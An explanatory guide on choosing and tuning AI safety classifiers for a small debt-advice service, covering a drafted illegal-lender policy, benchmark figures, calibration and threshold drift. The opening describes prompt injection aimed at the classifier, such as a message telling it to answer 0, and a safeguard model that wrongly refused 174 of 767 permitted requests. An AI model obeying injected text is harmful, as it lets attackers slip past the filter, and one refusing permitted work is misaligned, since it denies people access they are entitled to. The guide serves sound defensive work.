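The message comes from a stranger and may contain instructions, such as a line telling the safeguard model to answer 0. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which a user tries to make the model say a forbidden phrase. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. OpenAI ran this test on the models as chatbots, a use it advises against, so the rates may differ for classification. People in debt have little reason to attack the filter, but a fraudster on a community forum might have one. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents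 a newer policy-reading model that receives the policy in the system instruction and the content in a separate area marked as untrusted.

### A policy for illegal lenders

The debt-advice company's clearest missing category is the user who has borrowed from an illegal lender. A first draft of a policy might read:

> Borrowing from an illegal lender, version 1
>
> Question: Does the message suggest that the user has borrowed from an unlicensed lender, or is under pressure from one? Judge the situation, even if the wording is polite.
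>
> Definition: An unlicensed lender lends money for profit without the licence that the law requires. Users may call this person a friend, a neighbour or "a man I know".
>
> Answer 1 if the message describes:
> - a private individual who charges interest or keeps raising the debt
> - a private individual who threatens the user over a loan
> - a lender who is holding the user's bank card or passport
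>
> Answer 0 if the message describes only:
> - an interest-free loan from family or friends
> - letters, calls or visits about a debt to a bank, a licensed lender or a council
> - a general question about loan sharks
>
> If you are in real doubt, answer 1.
>
> Examples:
> - "I borrowed £200 off my neighbour and he's round every Friday wanting more." Answer: 1
> - "My sister lent me £200 and I feel awful that I can't pay her back yet." Answer: 0
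> - "He says I'll get my bank card back when I've paid." Answer: 1
> - "I'd never go to a loan shark, but the bank has turned me down." Answer: 0

The labels and worked examples follow the pattern of OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, a set of ready-made policies for the same model. The paired lists are adapted from IBM's policy format in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026). IBM's lists state what a chatbot's reply may and cannot contain, whereas the debt-advice company's lists describe users' messages, because the company is trying to recognise a user's situation. IBM's format also records what should happen after a match, and one standard option is to transfer the user to a person, which is what this company wants.

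gpt-oss-safeguard returns no score on which to set a threshold, so the policy's instruction about doubtful cases partly replaces one. If the policy raises too many false alarms, the company can reword that instruction, but it can't predict how much the results will change.

### How reliably does a model follow the policy?

OpenAI's main test gave the model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every policy.

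| Model | Items with every label right |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |

The 46.3% score counts an item as correct only if the model judges every policy correctly, so the model's accuracy on each policy could be much higher. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, 92.6% accuracy on each would produce a score of about 46% (0.926¹⁰). With two policies, the same score would mean 68% accuracy on each, and with twenty it would mean 96%. OpenAI did not publish the number of policies, so outsiders cannot calculate the accuracy on each. Errors probably also cluster on difficult items, in which case the accuracy on each policy is lower than these figures.

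The safeguard model beat gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model from 2025, by about three points. It beat gpt-oss-120b, the model OpenAI built it from, by almost 14, so the specialized training clearly helped. On ToxicChat, a public test of real chatbot queries, gpt-5-thinking did better, with an F1 score of 81.0 against 79.3 for the larger safeguard model.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a later test, shows which kinds of policy cause trouble. It uses 1,000 conversations written by language models in ten fields, including fraud and specialised advice, with three policies for each conversation. The simplest policies have about 16 independent rules. The next level has about 29, because it adds exceptions and conditions. The hardest level restates everything in invented terms, so that a model cannot fall back on what it learned in training. A model succeeds on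 a conversation only if it names exactly the rules the conversation broke.

| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, one rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |

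By the same arithmetic as before, 46.5% on 16 rules corresponds to about 95% accuracy on each rule. The collapse to 2.0% came when the safeguard model had to work out for itself how 29 rules affected one another. In the one-rule runs, the researchers had already organised the relevant context for each rule. A small company can do the same by writing several short policies with few exceptions and running each separately, at the price of one run per policy. (Some of the lost points may be the test's fault. Three language models set the labels by majority vote, and human experts agreed with just over 90% of those they checked.)

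Zhang and colleagues also found that when models got a single rule wrong, they had often matched a keyword without checking who made the statement or whether the speaker was denying it. This is why the draft policy includes the user who says they would never go to a loan shark.

The most worrying result for the debt-advice company comes from *SingGuard*, which tested whether models follow a policy that departs from the usual categories. The slower, reasoning version of SingGuard correctly judged 76% of items that were unsafe under both the policy and the usual categories. Its accuracy fell to 57% on items that only the policy forbade, and that was the highest of any model tested. A polite message about a neighbour's Friday visits belongs to this second group. The figure may not carry over to gpt-oss-safeguard, but it suggests that a written policy is least reliable in the cases where the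 company needs one.

Clear evidence in the message seems to help. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safeguard models respect authorisation. Each scenario keeps an action fixed, such as a refund, and changes only the evidence about whether somebody had permission, so a model cannot succeed by treating all refunds as suspicious. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model was right on all 160 test cases written in ordinary language. Qwen3Guard, which kept its fixed categories, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, which accepts customers' own criteria, allowed some forbidden actions and rejected some authorised ones.

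The same gpt-oss-safeguard model did worse on 1,215 requests governed by formal access rules of the kind software uses. It was right on 84.2%, compared with 99.1% for Qwen3.5-27B, a general model. Gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly refused 174 of 767 permitted requests. It denied one employee access to an expense claim she had submitted herself, because her right to see it followed from a chain of rules. Deciding whether someone may issue a refund is very different from recognizing a hint about a loan shark, but the result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the model applies plain rules well and linked rules badly.

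Jing and colleagues also found that when they asked a small general model to return its findings and evidence in a set structure along with the verdict, software could not read a decision in at least 117 of 160 answers. Forcing the output into a fixed schema solved this. The debt-advice company should ask the model for a single digit and send any unreadable answer to a member of staff.

### Does the reasoning justify its cost?

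OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and costly to run and can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples. The debt-advice company has no such classifier, so the accuracy limit hardly affects it.

Cost matters more to large platforms than to small ones. OpenAI keeps costs down by running small, fast classifiers first and passing only the content they flag to Safety Reasoner. The debt-advice company should not do the same with a general classifier, which would miss the loan-shark message and never pass it to the reasoning model. The company can instead check every message, since 100,000 a month is only a little over two a minute. It can also run the check in the background while the chat model replies, because the check is meant to alert staff and a delay of some seconds does no harm.

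Na questions whether the reasoning is worth having. He trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter model twice on the same examples, once to write out its reasoning before the verdict and once to give only the verdict. The average F1 scores were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When a reasoning model regenerated its reasoning several times, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. Na also compared his small classifier, LeanGuard, with a reasoning model trained on the same data. When false alarms were held to 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning model caught 10.1%.

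These results are strong evidence against using reasoning for fixed categories. They don't show whether it helps with written policies, because Na's models learned one set of labels in training and never had to interpret a new rule. Na expects reasoning to help when a policy takes several steps to apply, and Zhang and colleagues' results support this. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort made little difference on independent rules, but it added 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and 14.5 points on policies written in invented terms, on a measure that gives credit for near misses. A policy as short as the one for illegal lenders may need very little reasoning. The company can find out by running its test cases at low and high effort.

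The reasoning can also show staff where a policy is unclear, but they should treat it only as a clue. Na's evidence suggests that the reasoning often justifies a verdict the model would have given anyway, and OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material that does not reflect the policy.

Smaller models that can read a written policy may soon make cost a minor issue. *AdaGuard* comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the middle one was 89.3% and 71.8% accurate on two tests with user-written policies. The lower figure comes from DynaBench, which Zhang and colleagues criticise for including rules such as "Never use emojis", so it is a weak measure of safety.

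### Ready-made policies and tools

A company can adapt an existing policy instead of writing one from scratch. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced free policies for services with teenage users, written with advice from two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai. The policies cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services. Each comes with test examples, which OpenAI advises companies to run before using an edited policy.

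The homework company could adopt most of the pack in a day. The pack would probably catch the question about opening a betting account, but it would not catch cheating and does not cover debt. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and acknowledges that they do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies.

IBM also publishes sample policies, with a disclaimer that it does not endorse them. Its researchers tested their format on two small groups. In the first, five specialists in law, cybersecurity and AI revised policies for 102 risks, and a sixth person with authority in the organisation approved or rejected the results. Discussion reduced the list to 80, partly because many risks overlapped. In the second, three legal experts wrote a new policy from scratch. They understood the format easily, though they copied the files into Word to edit them. The trials suggest that people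 who don't program can write a usable policy. But all nine participants were experienced professionals, and the debt-advice company has nobody whose job is to debate definitions.

Granite Guardian, the IBM model in the authorisation test, accepts a criterion as short as one sentence and answers yes or no. IBM cautions that custom criteria "require testing". According to *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, the newer version has a balanced accuracy of 0.844 on a test of following several instructions at once, up from 0.458 for version 3.3. Guessing scores 0.5, so the older version did no better than chance. The improvement is in checking requirements such as format and length, and may not extend to recognising a threat.

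Language is another restriction. Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* page lists English as the only supported language. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in multiple languages by asking it questions as a chatbot, so the results do not measure how well it applies a policy. ROOST's *Open collaboration in action inside the open safeguard hackathon* describes volunteers testing the model with policies and prompts in languages other than English, particularly for humanitarian aid. A debt adviser whose clients write in Polish or Urdu would have to test the model in those languages too.

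### Testing a policy with few cases

If the company runs its policy on 100 genuine messages about illegal lenders and the model flags every one, the true miss rate could still be about 3%. With a true miss rate of 3%, the chance of seeing no misses in 100 messages would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only miss rates above about 3%. When a test finds no misses, dividing three by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit.

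| Harmful test cases, none missed | Highest miss rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One miss in 100 would raise the limit to nearly 5%. If 20 of the company's 200 serious messages each month concern illegal lenders, a 3% miss rate means missing about seven people a year.

The arithmetic holds only if the test cases resemble the messages the model will receive. A hundred variations by one colleague, all mentioning a neighbour and a Friday, provide much less evidence than messages from a hundred different people. But real cases are hard to find. At 20 in 100,000, staff would have to read about 5,000 messages to find each one, which takes about 14 hours at ten seconds a message. Searching only the messages the old filter flagged would be quicker, but would leave out the cases it missed. The company could ask experienced debt advisers to write messages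 based on clients they remember, and add real messages as they turn up.

A language model can also write test cases, but they need to be selected carefully. IBM's tools include a program that generates messages intended to break a policy and keeps only those that Granite Guardian rates as unsafe. That is reasonable for producing training data. But if the company tested Granite Guardian on those messages, the result would overstate how well the model detects harmful messages, because the program would already have discarded the ones the model missed.

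Harmless messages are plentiful, so the company should test at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random. Even with no false alarms in 1,000, the true rate could be 0.3%, or about 300 false alarms a month, which would take ten hours to review. The company should also set aside some harmful and some harmless messages until the policy is finished. Once staff have reworded a rule to fix a miss, testing the policy on that message no longer measures how it performs on new ones.

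### Does writing the policy make the company responsible?

OpenAI states that "the developer always decides what policy to use", where "developer" means the deployer. It also says in its announcement of the teen policies that deployers are "best positioned" to understand the risks of their own products. These statements might suggest that a company that writes its own policy is responsible for whatever the filter misses.

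This argument has some merit. With a fixed taxonomy, the debt-advice company could at least argue that loan sharks were missing from a list it did not write. If it uses a policy-reading model instead, it can add them in an afternoon, and it is responsible for the omission if it never does. The company also knows better than any supplier how its users talk about money.

But a company that knows its users may still not know how to write rules that a model will apply correctly. OpenAI observes that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. Writing the policy also doesn't give the company control over how the model applies it. Whether the model follows a clear rule or falls back on its usual definition of harm depends largely on its training. The licence of gpt-oss-safeguard allows the company to retrain the model, but a ten-person firm has neither the labelled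 examples nor the expertise, so in practice it relies on the developer's training. A company has done its part if it wrote "answer 1 if a private individual charges interest" and the model answered 0 for a message saying that a private individual charges interest.

When the model misses a message it should have flagged, the company can help determine whether the policy or the model failed by showing both the policy and the message to two people who didn't help write the policy. If both would flag the message, the policy was clear enough and the model failed to apply it. If they disagree, or both would let it through, the wording is at fault and the company can correct it. A company that writes its own policy is therefore responsible for the rules and for testing them, while the developer remains responsible for how well its model follows rules in general.

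## What does a safeguard model's score mean, and how long does a threshold stay right?

Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, many safeguard models return a score. In the debt-advice example, the message about three missed payments scored 0.35 for self-harm, below the company's threshold of 0.5. The actual chance that the user is in danger usually differs from 35%, sometimes by a lot. The company can use the score without knowing that chance, as long as it knows how many serious and how many harmless messages score above and below the threshold. Those numbers can change even when the company hasn't changed any settings.

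### Where a score comes from

OpenAI describes each of its category scores as the model's confidence that the input contains content of that kind. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out how to get such a figure from a safeguard model built on a language model. Before the model writes "safe" or "unsafe", it computes a raw number for every word it might write next. The researchers take the raw numbers for those two words, here called u for "unsafe" and s for "safe", and convert them to a score between 0 and 1:

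score = eᵘ ÷ (eᵘ + eˢ)

If u is 2 and s is 1, the score is 0.73. The score measures how much more likely the model is to produce one word than the other. The calculation doesn't include how often similar messages turned out to be harmful.

This is how researchers can report scores for Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, which normally output only a label. A company that runs a downloaded model can do the same if its programmer can access the raw numbers. With a hosted service, the company has to use whatever score the supplier sends. Liu and colleagues left hosted services such as OpenAI's out of their study because those scores can't be read directly as probabilities.

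OpenAI also returns a yes-or-no flag with the scores, but its guide does not give the cut-offs behind the flag. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one customer reports that the service flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35. A single image proves little about the cut-offs in general, but a company that sets its own threshold at 0.5 may filter the same scores differently from one that follows the flag.

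### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Researchers usually look at confidence in the verdict, whether that verdict is "harmful" or "harmless", so a harm score of 0.02 counts as 98% confidence that the message is harmless.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the verdicts into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

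ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in group m and N is the total. An invented test of 1,000 messages might come out like this:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 90% | 8 points | 5.6 |

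The ECE is 8.1%. In the bottom row, the model's average confidence is 98%, which implies 14 mistakes in 700 verdicts, but it made 70. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. Suppose a program labelled all the debt-advice company's messages harmless with 99.8% confidence. Since 99.8% of them are harmless, its ECE would be zero, but it would miss all 200 serious messages. A similar pattern appeared in *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), which tested language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Among the five models in its main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items, more than any other.

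### How well calibrated are existing safeguard models?

Liu and colleagues made the first broad measurement of calibration in safeguard models, testing nine models on 12 datasets. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on users' messages, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on AI answers, for MD-Judge. They note that an ECE above 10% is usually considered poor. Several models, including the original Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3, gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of messages and 33.8% on another.

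All nine of those models are now old. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured 12 existing models, including newer ones, and compared them with its own model, LLaDA-Guard. The table shows some of the results. The last column comes from a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito, with the threshold at 0.5.

| Model | Average ECE | Harmless questions flagged |
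|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 12.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 16.6% | 31.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 72.1% |

Llama Guard 4 is worse calibrated than the model it replaced, and it did more than three times as badly on a related measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. So the newest version of a safeguard model may not have the most trustworthy scores.

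On ToxicChat, a dataset of chatbot queries, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 14.5% for Llama Guard 3, and Lek and colleagues measured 7.7% for the same model. Such a large difference suggests that the measured ECE depends on details of the set-up, such as the prompt format, as well as on the model. Comparing the two studies therefore doesn't show whether calibration has improved since 2024.

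Hu found an average ECE of about 13% for four dedicated safeguard models, compared with 20.5% for six general-purpose models doing the same job. He also tested a correction called temperature scaling, which divides the difference between u and s by a fixed temperature. With a temperature of 3, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.79. The best temperatures for the general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. The correction cut their ECE to between a third and a sixth of its original value without changing any verdicts.

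No verdict changed, because temperature scaling keeps the messages in the same order. A threshold of 0.98 on the old scale flags the same messages as 0.79 on the new one. The corrected scores are better estimates of probability, but the filter makes the same mistakes. For a company that only wants to decide which messages staff should read, the order matters much more than the scores themselves, and it can find a suitable threshold by counting errors on its own messages.

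Adjusting the threshold works only if the scores are spread out. If a model puts nearly all of its scores close to zero or one, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 changes almost nothing. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents a safeguard model for text and images that can give intermediate scores. A company can check how spread out its own model's scores are in a few minutes by plotting them for a thousand of its messages.

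### What a flag means when harm is rare

Suppose the debt-advice company finds a better model, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Each month the model catches 180 of the 200 serious messages, misses 20, and wrongly flags 998 of the 99,800 harmless ones. Of the 1,178 flagged messages, 15% are serious. If the same model were tested at the same threshold on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, about 99% of the messages it flagged would be harmful.

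The difference comes entirely from how rare serious messages are:

odds that a flag is real = (serious ÷ harmless messages) × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

For the company this is (200 ÷ 99,800) × (0.90 ÷ 0.01), or about 0.18, which is the ratio of 180 to 998.

Rarity affects the scores themselves in the same way. The score from LLaDA-Guard, for example, counts as a probability only on the assumption that harmful and harmless content are equally common, as Lek and colleagues state. A score of 0.9 then means odds of nine to one that a message is harmful. The debt-advice company has 499 harmless messages for every serious one, so the odds fall to 9 in 499, a probability of about 1.8%. To have an even chance of being serious, a message would need a score of 0.998. (This assumes that the company's messages resemble those in the test. Questions about payment dates are probably easier to recognise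 as harmless, so the true figure for a score of 0.9 is likely to be higher than 1.8%.)

The share of real flags can also change even if the filter's accuracy doesn't. If the number of serious messages doubles to 400 in January, when the Christmas bills arrive, the company catches 360, misses 40 and gets 996 false alarms, so 27% of the flags are now real. The filter is missing twice as many people in trouble, but staff reading the queue might think it had improved.

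Hu gives a formula for comparing thresholds or models when harm is rare:

cost = (share harmless × false-positive rate) + (share harmful × miss rate × λ)

λ (lambda) is the number of false alarms the company would accept to avoid one miss. Of the three thresholds in the company's original table, 0.3 is cheapest if λ is above 150, 0.8 is cheapest if it is below about 20, and 0.5 is cheapest in between. At two minutes per false alarm, 150 false alarms take five hours to read. A company that would gladly spend five hours to find one more person at risk of suicide should choose 0.3, provided it can find the staff.

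The formula leads to bad choices if the company sets λ too low. In Hu's comparison, the model that missed more than half of the harmful items ranked best when 5% or less of the content was harmful, unless misses carried a large penalty. His largest penalty treated a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. For the debt-advice company, that would make missing a person in danger only as bad as spending twenty minutes on reading.

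### When users' messages change

A threshold that suited the company at launch can stop being right because the traffic, the safeguard model or the chat model has changed. The traffic changes all the time, for example when a new kind of loan scam appears, an energy company raises its prices, or a university links to the chatbot and students start to use it. The safeguard model would still give any particular message the same score, but it now receives different messages.

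Evidence from other detectors suggests that a threshold often still works when the subject changes but sometimes fails badly. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) set a detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless items in each of 20 subject areas, then tried each threshold in the other 19. The median false-positive rate was 7%, which most companies could accept, but in the worst 5% of cases it was 26% or more.

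Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, studied whether a company could notice such a change. They trained a small toxicity classifier on older comments from news sites and tested it on comments from 2017. One of their monitors, which compared the overall text of the two periods by counting short sequences of characters, raised no alarm. The average score and the share of comments flagged also hardly moved. Yet attacks on people's identity had become more common by 3.25 percentage points, and toxic comments that the classifier missed had risen by 1.2 points as a share of all comments.

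The monitors that detected the change relied on human labels, so they would help little at a company that has nobody labelling its messages. The damage in this test was also small, with the classifier's recall on the 2017 comments at 84.5%, just below the 85% the researchers had aimed for when they set the threshold. The test shows that ordinary statistics can stay flat while misses rise, but it isn't evidence that a year or two of normal change makes a threshold useless.

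A bigger change did much more harm. When the researchers moved a toxicity classifier from one set of comments to another that people had written to be difficult for classifiers, recall fell to 71%. Retraining on 800 selected examples and choosing a new threshold brought recall back to 85%, but the reported accuracy implies that the updated classifier flagged roughly 71% of the harmless comments, up from about 63%. A company that looked only at recall would have missed that increase. The debt-advice company couldn't retrain a hosted model in any case.

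### When the supplier upgrades the safeguard model

Upgrading a safeguard model can change the score it gives the same message. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint, and warns customers that policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time", meaning that customers may have to choose new thresholds.

This may not have happened yet, since the September 2024 release was still in service in June 2026. But a customer who follows the guide's examples requests "omni-moderation-latest", so OpenAI decides when to switch that customer to a new version. The customer's software would keep working, with the same categories and the same scale from 0 to 1, so nothing would prompt anyone to check the threshold.

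The table above gives some idea of how changing models can affect a company that keeps its old threshold. A company that moved from Llama Guard 3 to Llama Guard 4 and kept its threshold at 0.5 would flag 6.8% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions instead of 5.2%, or about a third more false alarms. A company that moved from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version would see its false alarms on such questions fall from 31.9% to 19.8%. It could then lower its threshold to catch more harmful messages without raising more false alarms than before, but it wouldn't discover this if it left the threshold alone.

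A company that downloads an open-weight model avoids surprise upgrades, because the file on its machine stays the same until somebody replaces it. Renting the same model from a host does not give this protection.

The company can cheaply detect an unannounced upgrade by sending the same 20 messages to the service every morning and comparing the scores with the previous day's. If the model has not changed, the scores should be the same apart from tiny differences due to hardware. A clear change in several scores almost certainly means a new version.

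### When the company changes its chat model

The debt-advice company will probably replace its chat model more often than its safeguard model, because chat models improve quickly and suppliers retire old ones. How a new chat model affects the threshold depends on what the safeguard model reads.

If a safeguard model reads only the text of users' messages, switching to a new chat model doesn't change the score of any given message. The new chat model can still change what users write, for example by asking more follow-up questions, which draw longer and franker replies.

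Changing the chat model affects an output check more, because the new model writes the text that the safeguard model has to judge. Liu and colleagues compared safeguard models on answers from ten chat models. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on answers from Qwen and 39.4% on answers from Zephyr. Llama Guard 3's F1 score ranged from 60 to 91 across the chat models. Some of this variation is probably chance. Two of the safeguard models scored a perfect F1 of 100 on Qwen's answers, which suggests that the sample was small. F1 also depends on how many of the answers were harmful. Even so, a company that changes its chat model can't assume that the output check will work as well as before.

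The best evidence on chat-model updates concerns a different kind of safeguard, called a probe. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's internal states, the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing a message. Probes need very little extra computation because the chat model has already done most of it. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested whether a probe's threshold stays right after an update to the underlying model.

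Researchers trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of the harmless ones. They then replaced the language model with an updated version, kept the probe and threshold unchanged, and scored the same prompts again. They made 18 such comparisons, covering 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters.

The researchers measured the false-positive rate at the frozen threshold and the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. For example, if three harmless messages score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two harmful ones score 0.6 and 0.8, the AUROC is 1 and a threshold of 0.5 produces no errors. If an update then adds 0.15 to every score, the AUROC is still 1, but the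 harmless message that scored 0.4 now scores 0.55 and becomes a false alarm.

Real updates had much the same effect. The worst case was the change from the basic Mistral 7B model to its instruction-trained version, which raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and it changed by no more than that in any other comparison. On the debt-advice company's traffic, this rise in the false-positive rate would turn about 1,000 false alarms a month into about 15,000. Reading them would take about 500 hours, the full working time of more than three of the ten staff.

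Updating Mistral's instruction-trained model from version 0.1 to 0.2 had the opposite effect. The share of harmful prompts that the probe flagged fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC again hardly moved. This is the more dangerous failure because false alarms also fell, so a company would see a shorter queue and might well take that as an improvement.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, but most of those involved turning a basic model into an instruction-trained one, which a company with a working chatbot would not normally do. The other nine mainly covered updates to models that already had instruction training. The rate at least doubled in two of these, fell by more than half in one, and stayed within those limits in six. Four of these nine updates were new public releases that a company might adopt. The old threshold no longer held for two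 of the four, the Mistral update and the move from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, which slightly more than doubled the false-positive rate. Four releases are a very small sample for estimating how often a deployer should expect this problem. The Llama update also changed the default instructions that the model receives, so it is unclear whether the new model or the new instructions raised the rate.

The debt-advice company can't run a probe on the chat model it rents because it has no access to the model's internal states. The chat model's supplier can run one, and Shire and Kim cite work that informed the use of probes in Google's Gemini. The effect sizes Shire and Kim measured do not apply to safeguard models that read text. A text-reading safeguard model that screens inputs does not depend on the chat model. When a supplier upgrades a text-reading safeguard model, it normally retrains the entire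 model, which could change the scores more or less than updating a chat model while leaving its probe unchanged. Shire and Kim left successive Llama Guard releases out of their main comparisons because the harm categories had changed along with the model.

The arithmetic of thresholds does carry over, because it applies to anything that produces a score. A supplier may truthfully report that a new version ranks harmful content at least as well as the old one. A customer who keeps the same threshold could still get fifteen times as many false alarms, or catch half as much harmful content.

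*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a far worse failure, in which the ranking itself collapsed. The researchers trained a toxicity classifier on embeddings, lists of numbers a language model produces to represent a text. LionGuard 2, the Singaporean classifier, works in a similar way. They then disturbed the embeddings to imitate an update. AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, which is no better than chance, but the classifier's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. It gave 72% of its wrong verdicts with more than 80% confidence.

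This should not alarm users of such classifiers too much, because Sahoo and colleagues simulated the update instead of testing a real one, and they acknowledge in an appendix that real updates may behave differently. The disturbance they describe as small, about 2% of the embedding's length, adds up to about 60% by their own formula for random noise, which applies it in each of 896 dimensions. Shire and Kim used real updates and found that the ranking barely changed. The more useful result is that a classifier can stop working altogether while its confidence scores stay fairly high, so a company that tracks average confidence may not notice the failure.

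### Resetting the threshold

A ten-person company can correct this by keeping a fixed set of messages that people have labelled, scoring the set again after every change, and adjusting the threshold if the error rates have changed. A reasonable set for the debt-advice company would be 1,000 harmless messages and 100 serious ones. At 500 tokens each, scoring them all would cost about ten cents at DeepInfra's price for Llama Guard 4, and would be free with OpenAI's endpoint.

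To aim for a false-positive rate of 1%, the programmer sorts the harmless messages by score and sets the threshold at the tenth highest. Counting the serious messages at or above that threshold then gives the recall. After an upgrade the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Old model, threshold 0.50 | New model, threshold 0.50 | New model, threshold 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
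| Harmless messages flagged, of 1,000 | 10 | 42 | 10 |
| Serious messages flagged, of 100 | 90 | 95 | 86 |
| Expected false alarms a month | 998 | 4,192 | 998 |
| Expected misses a month | 20 | 10 | 28 |

The new threshold returns false alarms to their earlier level, but the company now misses eight additional serious messages a month. Without the fixed set, it would not know about this tradeoff. It could choose a threshold between 0.50 and 0.68, or keep the old model if the supplier still offers it.

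Shire and Kim tested this repair on their probes. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts returned the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons in the first group. Counting how many stored prompts crossed the old threshold was also a good way to tell whether a repair was needed. Across 156 comparisons at different depths of the models, this count detected 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a check based on AUROC, and it correctly cleared 89% of the other comparisons.

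*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* reached a similar result for detectors that handle images and text.

That paper, from November 2026, applied thresholds from one dataset to another, with a target of 5% false positives. The old threshold missed the target in 9 of 16 configurations for one model and 11 of 16 for the other. In the worst case, the false-positive rate was 79%. Thresholds that were reset using harmless examples from the new dataset met the target every time, though this doesn't guarantee the same rate on future traffic.

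The most basic limit on this repair is sample size. When only ten of 1,000 harmless messages score at or above the threshold, chance plays a large part in where the threshold falls. The true false-positive rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%, or between about 480 and 1,700 false alarms a month for the company. With 5,000 harmless messages, the range narrows to roughly 0.7% to 1.3%. Recall on the serious messages is even less certain. If the model flags 90 out of 100, its true recall could be as low as 83% or as high as 94%. The company can learn more from a small set by comparing the old and new models message by message. If the new model misses six people whom the old one caught, staff can read their messages and judge how bad the loss is.

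Even a couple of labelling errors can change the threshold. A random sample of 1,000 of the company's messages will contain about two serious ones. If nobody notices them, they will probably be among the highest scorers and push the threshold up. Staff can find most of the mistakes that affect the threshold by checking only the 50 messages with the highest scores. They should also remove names and account numbers before storing anything.

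Resetting the threshold controls false alarms but doesn't improve how well the model ranks prompts. In Shire and Kim's worst case, the probe flagged 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. If recall falls too far, the company needs a different model. A model that returns only a verdict has no threshold to reset, but the company can still run the fixed set through it after each change and count the errors.

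The fixed set also can't reveal changes in what users send, because an unchanged model always gives the same stored messages the same scores. The company therefore needs to replace part of the set with recent messages, perhaps every three months, and keep the rest for comparison.

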